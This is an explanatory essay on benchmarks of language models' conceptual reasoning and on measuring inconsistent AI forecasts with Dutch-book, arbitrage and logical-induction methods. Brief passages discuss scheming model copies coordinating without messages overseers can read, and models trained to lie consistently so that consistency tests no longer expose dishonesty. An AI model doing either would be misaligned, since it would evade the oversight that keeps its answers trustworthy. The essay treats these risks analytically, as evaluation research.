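The current dataset has 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average overall marks, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A model that gave every argument half the experts' mark would score 100, so a model doesn't lose points for being consistently too harsh or too generous.

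There is a good reason to ignore this kind of error. In an earlier release of the dataset, the average overall mark was a little over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a smaller squared error than someone who gave every argument that average. Scoring by squared error would have rewarded staying close to the average more than understanding the arguments. The drawback is that LMCA provides very little evidence about calibration.

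DTBench, which does have an answer key, asks about what Epoch AI calls "Newcomb-like problems", in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a model must each decide, without communicating, whether to share a prize or try to grab it. If one copy grabs, the other probably will too. On evidential decision theory, each copy should take this into account, while on causal decision theory it should consider only what its own choice causes. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but they can usually agree on what each one recommends. DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, and a model can get 40 per cent of them right by guessing. Another 130 questions ask about the model's own attitudes to such problems and don't count towards the index.

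### A consistency question for two instances

ACCoRD tests whether a model's credences and preferences on conceptual questions are logically consistent. To see how an item works, let A be the claim that a perfect computer simulation of a human brain would be conscious, and B the claim that it would be wrong to delete one. (This example is invented.) A researcher asks one instance of a model for the probability of A, and it answers 0.4. She asks another instance, which can't see the first conversation, for the probability that A and B are both true, and it answers 0.5. But A can be true either with B or without it, so

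P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

With these answers, P(A and not B) would have to be −0.1, which is impossible. P(A and B) must therefore never exceed P(A). One of several ways to score the size of a violation is by how much money a bettor could win from it.

Asking separate instances makes the test harder. An instance that had just given 0.4 for A could adjust its answer for "A and B" to 0.3, whatever it would have said if asked only about "A and B". But separate instances also introduce noise, because a model's answers to the same question vary. If its answers range from 0.35 to 0.55 for A and from 0.3 to 0.5 for "A and B", a single pair can break the rule even though the averages obey it. Averaging several answers would fix this, but it wouldn't help a model that misjudges how the two claims are related.

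Language models generated the ACCoRD items, nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The team then checked and approved 567 by hand, about 4 per cent, and only these count towards the index. Checking by hand is worthwhile because a badly worded item can make a sensible answer count as a mistake. For example, if the second question words A as a weaker claim than the first does, a model may reasonably give "A and B" a higher probability than it gave A alone.

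Cooper and colleagues draw two conclusions from inconsistency. If a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people shouldn't trust its reasoning about them by default. If it is very inconsistent on conceptual questions in general, its conceptual reasoning is probably poor. They don't say that a consistent model is right, and this doesn't follow. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes the item above, because 0.5 doesn't exceed 0.5. Its credences in a claim and its negation also correctly sum to 1. It would fail a question about three rival theories of which exactly one is true, because its credences would sum to 1.5. A model with absurd but systematic views about consciousness could pass that question too.

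A perfectly consistent model still gets all 20 of the index's ACCoRD points even if its views are absurd, and only the other two benchmarks can lower its total for that.

### The scores so far

On 10 August 2026, the highest score was 73.6, achieved by Claude Opus 5, with a margin of error of 2.1 points either way. A score of 0 corresponds to guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91 because human ratings are noisy. Even an ideal judge of arguments would score only about 85 on LMCA, while an ideal reasoner could score about 100 on the other two benchmarks:

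0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. The team updates its public leaderboard as companies release new models, so 73.6 is the record only as of that August date. Epoch AI also publishes the LMCA scores, but takes them from this leaderboard and so doesn't provide an independent check. DTBench has little room left to show improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of its questions correctly. The best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD are still well below their ceilings. The team loosely expects LMCA to start saturating around August 2027 and is very uncertain about ACCoRD.

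The weights make the index a poor guide to consistency. If a model improved by ten points on ACCoRD and nothing else changed, its index score would rise by two points, which is within the margin of error on the top score. The ACCoRD score on its own is a better measure for studying probabilistic consistency.

### How much depends on one expert

Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA. She was the only expert to rate many of them, so the experts' average for those arguments is her rating.

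Her team tested how much this matters by having four to six people rate about fifty arguments independently and then discuss their differences for seven or eight hours. The discussion reduced most large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters held opposite views about whether an argument's conclusion was true but largely agreed about how strong the argument was. This gives some support to rating arguments instead of conclusions, though raters' views will naturally converge when they spend a day persuading one another.

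Three large disagreements remained. One was over an argument against the claim that lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom because only interference by other people can do that. The argument is that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by their government, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave this argument 0.35 overall, and the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If Cooper's rating were the only one, a model that agreed with the other three raters would look mistaken.

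The team can reply that its experts still agree with one another more closely than models agree with them. On 209 arguments in the earlier release, Caspar Oesterheld's marks differed from Cooper's first marks by 0.139 on a weighted measure of error, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. But Oesterheld and Cooper work closely together, and Cooper et al. accept that different raters might have produced different results. A model could therefore raise its score partly by learning the tastes of a small group of researchers.

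A model could also learn to recognise who wrote an argument. In the earlier release, arguments written by language models were disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the team were almost always strong. The paper warns that a model could do well by using such differences without understanding the arguments.

### Applying the three tests

The separability test is whether a quality can be raised without changing general capability or deception. The evidence so far is discouraging. When Cooper and colleagues ranked about forty models on the earlier release of LMCA, newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones. They had thought this might not happen, because training a model to please its users could damage its judgement. The index has risen steadily since then, which also suggests that ordinary training is improving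 these skills, so there may be fewer neglected problems for outsiders to work on.

One reply is that qualities can rise together even if each can be improved separately. Older children tend to have bigger feet and know more words, but a teacher can expand a child's vocabulary without changing their shoe size. Similarly, newer models may be better at both coding and judging arguments because companies improve many things at once.

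Some of the team's results support this reply. The earlier study compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning that has greatly improved performance in mathematics and coding. With thinking, error on LMCA was slightly lower in six pairs, slightly higher in three and the same in one. The team's best guess is that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over well to conceptual questions. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on the index.

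This is useful evidence that the index measures something other than general capability. But the thinking experiment shows that models can get better at mathematics without getting much better at judging arguments, while the separability test requires evidence that they can get better at judging arguments without getting much better at mathematics. To get that evidence, researchers would have to train a model specifically on conceptual reasoning and measure its coding, mathematics and deception before and after. They can already use LMCA as one of the measurements in such experiments. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which studies a different trait, uses 747 of LMCA's rated arguments to evaluate models.

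The index can't yet settle the relative-progress test either, because the announcement plots scores against time, and almost every capability of language models has improved over that time, including dangerous ones. It would be more informative to compare how much two models help safety research when they are equally good at coding and hacking but have different index scores. The team could reply that what matters is when good conceptual reasoning arrives relative to dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to track the index alongside measures of those capabilities.

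On the asymmetry test, the announcement reports no measurement of deception, and some of the skills in the index could clearly help a misaligned system. DTBench, for example, covers reasoning about copies of oneself and about accurate predictions of one's own behaviour. A safety researcher needs this reasoning to work out how AI systems might fail to cooperate, but copies of a scheming model could use it to coordinate without sending messages that overseers might read.

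williawa would treat a rising index score as a warning. On this view, better conceptual reasoning brings forward the arrival of coherently misaligned agents, which leaves people less opportunity to get useful work from AIs on narrower tasks. Supporters of the research, whom williawa quotes, consider faster scheming a much more important downside than faster AI progress in general, though they still expect safety to gain more. A deception measurement would therefore test the risk that the supporters themselves take most seriously.

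The team could reply that researchers have to measure conceptual reasoning before they can study its effect on deception. It could also point out that LMCA rewards sound arguments rather than merely persuasive ones. For example, the rubric gives an appeal to authority no credit for strength, so training on it needn't teach a model to manipulate people with crude tricks. But a model that can predict which arguments a careful expert will accept is also better able to mislead that expert.

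## Measuring inconsistent forecasts by the money a bettor could win

One option in ACCoRD is to score inconsistent forecasts by how much money a bettor could win from them. The idea goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 used bets to explain why credences should obey the probability axioms. The method suits questions nobody can check because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

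### Why inconsistent credences lose money

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that a bill will pass and a credence of 0.6 that it will fail. If she bets by her credences, she regards 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the bill passes, and for one that pays £1 if it fails. She will buy or sell either ticket at that price. A bettor can therefore sell her both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets £1 back and loses 20p whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.4, the bettor could make one by buying the two tickets from her for 80p and collecting £1.

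De Finetti proved that a bettor can make a Dutch book against a set of credences if and only if they are inconsistent. If the credences are consistent, each bet is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, so any combination of bets has an average payoff of zero, weighted by those probabilities. Payoffs that average zero can't all be positive, so the bettor can't be sure of winning.

Researchers who study language models use the bettor's guaranteed profit only to measure how inconsistent a set of answers is. The theorem doesn't show that an inconsistent forecaster will lose money, since she can refuse to bet, and a language model has no money to lose.

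### Checking answers against each other

The bettor doesn't need to know whether the bill will pass. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general test for AI systems whose answers people can't verify. The tester asks a model several questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers break that relation. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the test can't show which.

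Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns, when neither side can castle, does not change who is winning. Yet across 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). A system can therefore be superhuman at a task and still make errors that a beginner could spot. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves made it stronger, but cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

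The language models of 2023 did much worse. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would get worse from one year to the next, although a record can only improve. When asked to make bail decisions, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to release a suspect who had committed more crimes.

Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules that hold without exception, so that a violation of one is a real error, and accepted that their checks would miss many errors. Passing the checks on random questions is also weak evidence of consistency. When they used an algorithm to search for chess positions where the chess engine Leela would fail the checks, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random sampling.

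### Generating related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated version for forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the study, so the team could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

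GPT-4o then combined these questions into sets with a known logical structure. For example, it would turn "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the economy grow?" into one question about both happening and another about at least one happening. To avoid absurd pairings, such as the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, the team had a model rate 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the 200 most relevant for each type of check. Another model call rejected sets with faulty logic. For example, "at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" implies "Asia will have at least 3 billion people by 2050" only if the world then has at least 6 billion people.

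Faulty questions can still get through. In one of the paper's example questions, the title is about SpaceX landing people on Mars before 2030, but the detailed rules count any landing up to the end of 2030. If a model writes the opposite question from the title alone, the answer to both questions is "yes" if people land in mid-2030. A forecaster who thinks such a landing is possible should then give the pair probabilities that sum to more than 1, which would count as a violation. Checking items by hand, as the ACCoRD team did, is slower but more likely to catch such faults.

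Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, listed with their rules in the table below. They tested fifteen forecasters built from eight models from 2024, some of which wrote out their reasoning first. Each forecaster answered every question in a set separately.

### Two ways to score a violation

A bookmaker who never changed his prices would lose to the same Dutch book again and again, so the bettor's profit would be infinite. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker whose price moves with each trade and whose payments follow a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to r receives

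ln(r) − ln(p) if the claim is true

ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it is false.

The arbitrage score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the forecaster's prices to consistent ones. In the example of the bill, the prices are 0.6 for passing and 0.6 for failing, and the trader moves both to 0.5. If the bill passes, she loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the first claim and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the second. Her profit is 0.041, and by symmetry it is the same if the bill fails. The paper's formula for credences x in a claim and y in its negation agrees:

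−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)) = −2 ln(2 × √0.24) ≈ 0.041.

The unit is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. In the imagined market, with a one-dollar subsidy from the market maker, the bettor's profit is about four cents.

Small violations get very low scores. Credences of 0.5 and 0.51 score about 0.0001, while 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, so a gap ten times as large scores about a hundred times as much. Paleka and colleagues count anything below 0.01 as a pass, because a model that gives 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next isn't badly flawed.

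Their frequentist score handles noise differently. It compares the forecaster with an imaginary one who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. Chance alone would make that forecaster's answers slightly inconsistent, so the score divides the size of the violation by the spread that chance would produce. For a claim and its negation it is roughly

|x + y − 1| / √(x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)),

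which gives 0.29 for 0.6 and 0.6. The threshold is 0.129, which a forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed about once in a hundred times. The figure of 400 is a choice, not a measurement of how much any real model's answers vary. This score grows in proportion to the gap instead of its square, so frequent small violations have more influence on a model's average.

o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed often by either threshold. On the questions from forecasting websites, its answers to a claim and its negation failed the arbitrage threshold 58 per cent of the time, and its answers to a claim and a rewording of it failed 56 per cent of the time.

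### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Once the outcomes were known, Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Rule | Website questions, arbitrage | Website questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
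|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
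| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
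| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities predict accuracy well on both sets of questions. Most of the others don't predict it reliably. Negation, the simplest check, has a fairly strong positive correlation with accuracy on one set and a negative correlation on the other. The results also depend on the choice of score. On the website questions, ExpEvidence predicts accuracy well under the frequentist score but poorly under the arbitrage score.

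The statistical evidence for these correlations is weak. The news results cover only twelve forecasters, several of which share an underlying model. The overall arbitrage correlation of 0.49 is below the threshold of about 0.58 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level with twelve independent forecasters.

For the separability test, it matters whether consistency predicts accuracy only because better models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation. They also found that the error rate on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, correlates with the same Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, compared with 0.92 and 0.71 for the Cond check under the arbitrage score. This suggests that consistent conditional probabilities reflect something about forecasting that a general exam doesn't measure,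 but picking the best of ten checks after seeing the results exaggerates the difference.

### Removing the bettor's profit

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by putting a wrapper called ArbitrageForecaster around GPT-4o-mini. Given a question, the wrapper generates the related questions for one of the checks and gets the model's answers to all of them. It then finds the consistent prices that guarantee the trader's profit and returns the corrected answer to the original question.

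This doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The wrapper combines the first two into about 0.55. Asked the reworded question, it combines the last two into about 0.65, so its answers still disagree. Applying the wrapper to itself narrows the gap, but the cost grows very quickly. With all ten checks and four layers, one question would cost about $2,500 even on this cheap model. The team therefore ran only a few versions, with these results after four rounds on the news questions:

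| Rule that the wrapper enforces | Average violation of that rule | Average violation of all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003; 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.030 → 0.031 | 0.185 → 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

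Each version became more consistent on its own rule, but this didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. Enforcing Negation raised the average violation of Cond from 0.062 to 0.131 and made the forecasts less accurate. Enforcing ExpEvidence reduced violations of all ten rules and made the forecasts slightly more accurate. The team had expected ExpEvidence to help because it brings other relevant events into the forecast. It may also help by averaging several answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

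Removing a guaranteed loss can make a forecaster worse, because the correction guarantees a better total score across the related questions, but the wrapper returns only one of the answers. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation. The correction changes these to about 0.82 and 0.18. If the claim is true, the answer to the negated question has improved, but the answer that the user sees has worsened from 0.9 to 0.82. This will happen often if the model is better at plain questions than at negated ones, because the correction then mixes a good answer with a bad one.

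The wrapper shows that a model can have a particular kind of consistency without being accurate, which makes that kind of consistency less valuable. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their score could learn tricks such as answering 0.5 to everything, and they suggest choosing checks at random or having an adversary look for the ones a model will fail. They also say that anyone who trains models for consistency should first consider how this could help or harm safety. One possible harm is that the training could make consistency tests less effective at exposing dishonest answers. Fluri and colleagues hope the tests can do this because the truth should be easier to tell consistently than a lie, but a model trained enough for consistency might lie consistently too.

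### Every bet at once

A forecaster can pass each of ten checks and still be open to a Dutch book that combines many answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) look for the best combination of bets against a whole set of answers. They divide a share's next daily return into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation either side. Combinations of these ranges give 14 possible events, such as "the return is negative" or "the return isn't in the top range". The model is given the past 60 daily returns and answers one question per session, with no memory of the other sessions. Because the events come from fixed ranges and templates, the questions are much less likely to contain faulty logic than questions written by a model, but the results cover only one subject.

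Andrews and Sarkar limit the bettor's total stake to 1 and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the highest profit the bettor can guarantee. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bettor who puts a third of the stake on each of the three claims makes a third of that shortfall, 0.0111, whatever happens. This profit is also the smallest error that could explain the answers, meaning that some consistent set of credences lies within 0.0111 of every number the model gave and no consistent set lies closer.

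This score weighs violations differently from the two in the earlier study. Applying all three to the same pairs of answers gives:

| Credences in a claim and its negation | Arbitrage score (Paleka and colleagues) | Frequentist score (Paleka and colleagues) | Profit per unit staked (Andrews and Sarkar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
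| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

By profit per unit staked, the last pair is half as bad as 0.6 and 0.6, but it is worse by the other two scores, which give more weight to errors near certainty. Suppose the claim is that a new AI model is safe to release. One answer puts the chance that it isn't safe at 1 per cent, and the other implies 11 per cent. For rare disasters, this difference matters much more than the difference between 50 and 60 per cent, so the logarithmic score seems the better choice for questions about safety. The simpler score is easier to interpret for everyday forecasts.

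Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This may be partly because daily returns are very hard to predict. A model whose forecasts match how often past returns fell in each range will be both consistent and about as accurate as any forecaster can be.

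GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more consistent than the newer and more capable Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the best evidence so far that probabilistic consistency isn't just general capability. But every model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some may have scored badly because they did less reasoning on each question. Andrews and Sarkar also haven't shown that the ranking would stay the same with different prompts.

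### How much depends on the way of asking

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely and found that its consistency depends heavily on how the questions are asked. When they asked about all 14 events in one session, the bettor's profit almost disappeared. The model can therefore follow the rules when it sees the related questions together, but it doesn't work out the related answers when it sees only one question. Separate sessions are the more realistic test if different people ask about different parts of a problem.

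Random variation explains very little of the inconsistency here, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical across five runs. Averaging the runs reduced the inconsistency only slightly. For a model with more variable answers, a researcher has to decide whether to count noise as inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues say it should count, because a model that often contradicts itself by chance alone isn't fit for high-stakes decisions, even if averaging would fix the problem. A researcher who wants to know whether the model's answers are consistent once the noise is removed would average the runs first.

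Irrelevant remarks in the prompt often had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of them made the model significantly less consistent. One of the largest increases in inconsistency came from a note saying that the person's gut feeling was about 70 per cent. Unlike the coffee remark, this note could arguably justify some inconsistency, because the model saw the same note whether the question was about an event or its opposite. Someone who treats the gut feeling as weak evidence should raise the probability of the event in one session and of its opposite in the other, and the two may then reasonably sum to more than 1.

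In the standard theory, credences belong to claims, so rewording a claim must not change its credence. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise that some sentences were equivalent and was therefore open to Dutch books. But a reasoner with limited computation can't always recognise that two complicated sentences are equivalent.

The choice of questions also affects the score. Adding questions to a set can raise the bettor's guaranteed profit but never lower it. To separate the effect of logical structure from that of the number of questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions. Some included all the joint events that add up to one of the simpler events, while others spread the joint events around. The profit was higher for the first kind, by 0.001 for questions about two shares and 0.002 for questions about two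 days. A consistency score is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of questions, and two models can be compared only on the same set.

### Adding up the parts

Several newer tests concentrate on one rule, the law of total probability. If exactly one of several possibilities z must hold, then

P(X) = the sum, over every z, of P(z) × P(X given z).

Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance to a rail strike, a 90 per cent chance to a late delivery if there is a strike, and a 20 per cent chance to a late delivery if there isn't. Its probability for a late delivery should then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If it says 0.25 when asked directly, its answer depends on how the person asking divides up the question. The ExpEvidence check makes this comparison for two possibilities, here strike and no strike.

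*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether leading language models follow this rule without special training. The possibilities in its tests are hidden explanations. These matter for Scientist AI, a proposed safe design that can answer a question directly or by averaging over such explanations. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies the same principle to systems that sort text into categories and subcategories, and compares the size of the disagreement with accuracy and calibration. It also describes a related method by Wolf and colleagues, who compare a model's estimate for a whole population with one built from its estimates for smaller groups.

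Any test of this kind needs weights for the parts. If a researcher takes the sizes of age groups from a census but the model's own estimates differ, the two totals can disagree even though the model's credences are consistent. Asking the model for the weights avoids this, but adds more answers that may be noisy or depend on the wording.

A model that breaks the rule is also easy to exploit without betting. A company that wants to release a product can ask the model for the overall risk, then for the risk broken down by type of accident, then by type of user, and report the lowest total.

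## Consistency for a reasoner with limited computation

The tests above check relations that are easy to see, such as the one between a claim and its negation. Full consistency with the probability axioms also requires giving probability 1 to every claim that must be true, including claims that nobody has worked out yet. For example, the claim that the billionth digit of pi is 7 is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so a consistent reasoner has to give it a credence of exactly 1 or 0. But a sensible person who hasn't computed the digit would give it about 0.1, because there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour one. Philosophers call the requirement to be certain of every logical truth logical omniscience, and no real reasoner can meet it.

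The betting argument leads to the same requirement. A bettor who has computed the digit and found a 7 can pay the sensible person 10 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. By de Finetti's definition this is a Dutch book, although the person's only mistake was not doing a very long calculation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the world. Bayes' rule covers how to update after looking at how a coin landed, but standard probability theory has no rule for updating while working out a digit of pi, which takes only more thinking. Many practical questions involve some logical uncertainty. For example, when an engineer gives an AI a program's source code and asks whether the program could ever delete a certain file, the code may already settle the answer, but the AI may not be able to work it out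 in time.

Even checking a set of credences for consistency is hard. Thirty unrelated claims can be true or false in about a billion combinations, and each extra claim doubles the number. The credences are consistent only if some way of spreading probability over those combinations reproduces every credence. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most experts doubt one exists. Andrews and Sarkar could find the best bets against a whole set of forecasts because each day's return fell into one of only four ranges.

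In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard that requires people to respect only the logical facts they know. Someone may then assign probability 0.1 to the digit being 7 until they do the calculation. This removes the absurd requirement, but it also lets them assign 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the other nine digits before calculating. These credences are plainly unreasonable, even though they sum to 1 and break no rule the person knows.

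### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard that also covers the time before a proof arrives. They imagine a reasoner who posts a price every day for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

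Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. Each trader is a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains have no limit. A gain or loss counts as possible on a given day if it is consistent with the proofs published by then. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices.

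Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof appears on day 10. Until then, as far as the published proofs show, the trader could lose everything it has spent, at most $4.50. After that, every share is certainly worth $1, so by day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead. Its profit keeps growing without limit, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor. A reasoner that assigns probability 0.1 to the billionth digit of pi being 7, and corrects the price once someone computes the digit, loses only a limited amount. To make unlimited profits from digits of pi, a trader would need an efficient way to find one underpriced digit after another.

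Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. Their algorithm lists the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those later in the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost nothing. Such prices might not exist if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling. For example, if a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could profit at any price by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or more. Each trader's orders must therefore change continuously with the prices, which guarantees a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

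This criterion implies that the price of every sentence eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. It also implies that the final prices obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the only way to prove this for a given input is to run it. The inductor learns to give those three outputs a high total probability on new inputs, long before anyone could finish running the program on them. If late digits of pi are unpredictable to efficient programs, the inductor gives each about a 10 per cent chance of being 7.

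Even in theory, no computable reasoner can have consistent credences in the limit and also approach certainty in every true general claim about numbers as it sees more and more cases of the claim, though one might want it to do both.

### Why this says little about any particular day

All these guarantees hold eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. A logical inductor would still be one if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days.

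There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any price below $1, such as 99 cents, and give a date after which the sentence would stay above that price if it were a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking for a price that is still too low after its deadline. One of these would always turn up, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can decide whether every sentence is provable, so no program can supply the dates.

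A good reasoner can also look badly calibrated for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of pi decides whether a whole block is true. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 0.5. If a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences the reasoner has given 0.5 so far will have been true.

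Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical. Researchers also can't test whether a language model is a logical inductor, because any experiment covers only a finite period of its answers. The criterion is still a useful guide to which inconsistencies matter. Uncertainty about a hard logical fact is excusable, but repeatedly giving "A and B" a higher probability than A is not, because a very simple program could keep profiting from the error.

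### Coming closer to consistency

If no reasoner can be fully consistent, it isn't obvious why anyone should care about consistency. One answer is that consistency is an ideal to approach as closely as possible. This answer requires a way to measure how far a reasoner is from it and a reason to think that getting closer is an improvement.

*Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares three ways of measuring how inconsistent a person's credences are overall: looking for parts of the credences that are consistent among themselves, calculating the loss from a Dutch book with limited stakes, and calculating the distance to the nearest consistent credences. Staffel favours one particular Dutch book measure and the distance measure that corresponds to it.

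If the bettor's total stake is limited, the guaranteed profit depends only on the forecaster's worst inconsistency, whereas if each bet is limited separately, the profits from all the inconsistencies add up. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. If the bettor may stake 1 in total, the guaranteed profit is 0.1. It is still 0.1 if the forecaster makes the same mistake about ten unrelated claims, because the bettor has to divide the stake among the pairs or use it all on one. If the bettor may instead stake 1 on every answer, the profit rises from 0.2 for one mistake to 2 for ten.

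Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* argues that getting closer to consistency is better. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, there is always some way to move inconsistent credences towards consistency that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek thinks this argument needs a small change. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation illustrates the argument. In the table, accuracy is the sum of the two squared errors, so lower is better.

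| Credences in the claim and its negation | Error if the claim is true | Error if it is false | Bettor's profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.100 | 1.300 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 and 0.25 | 0.085 | 1.285 | 0.05 |
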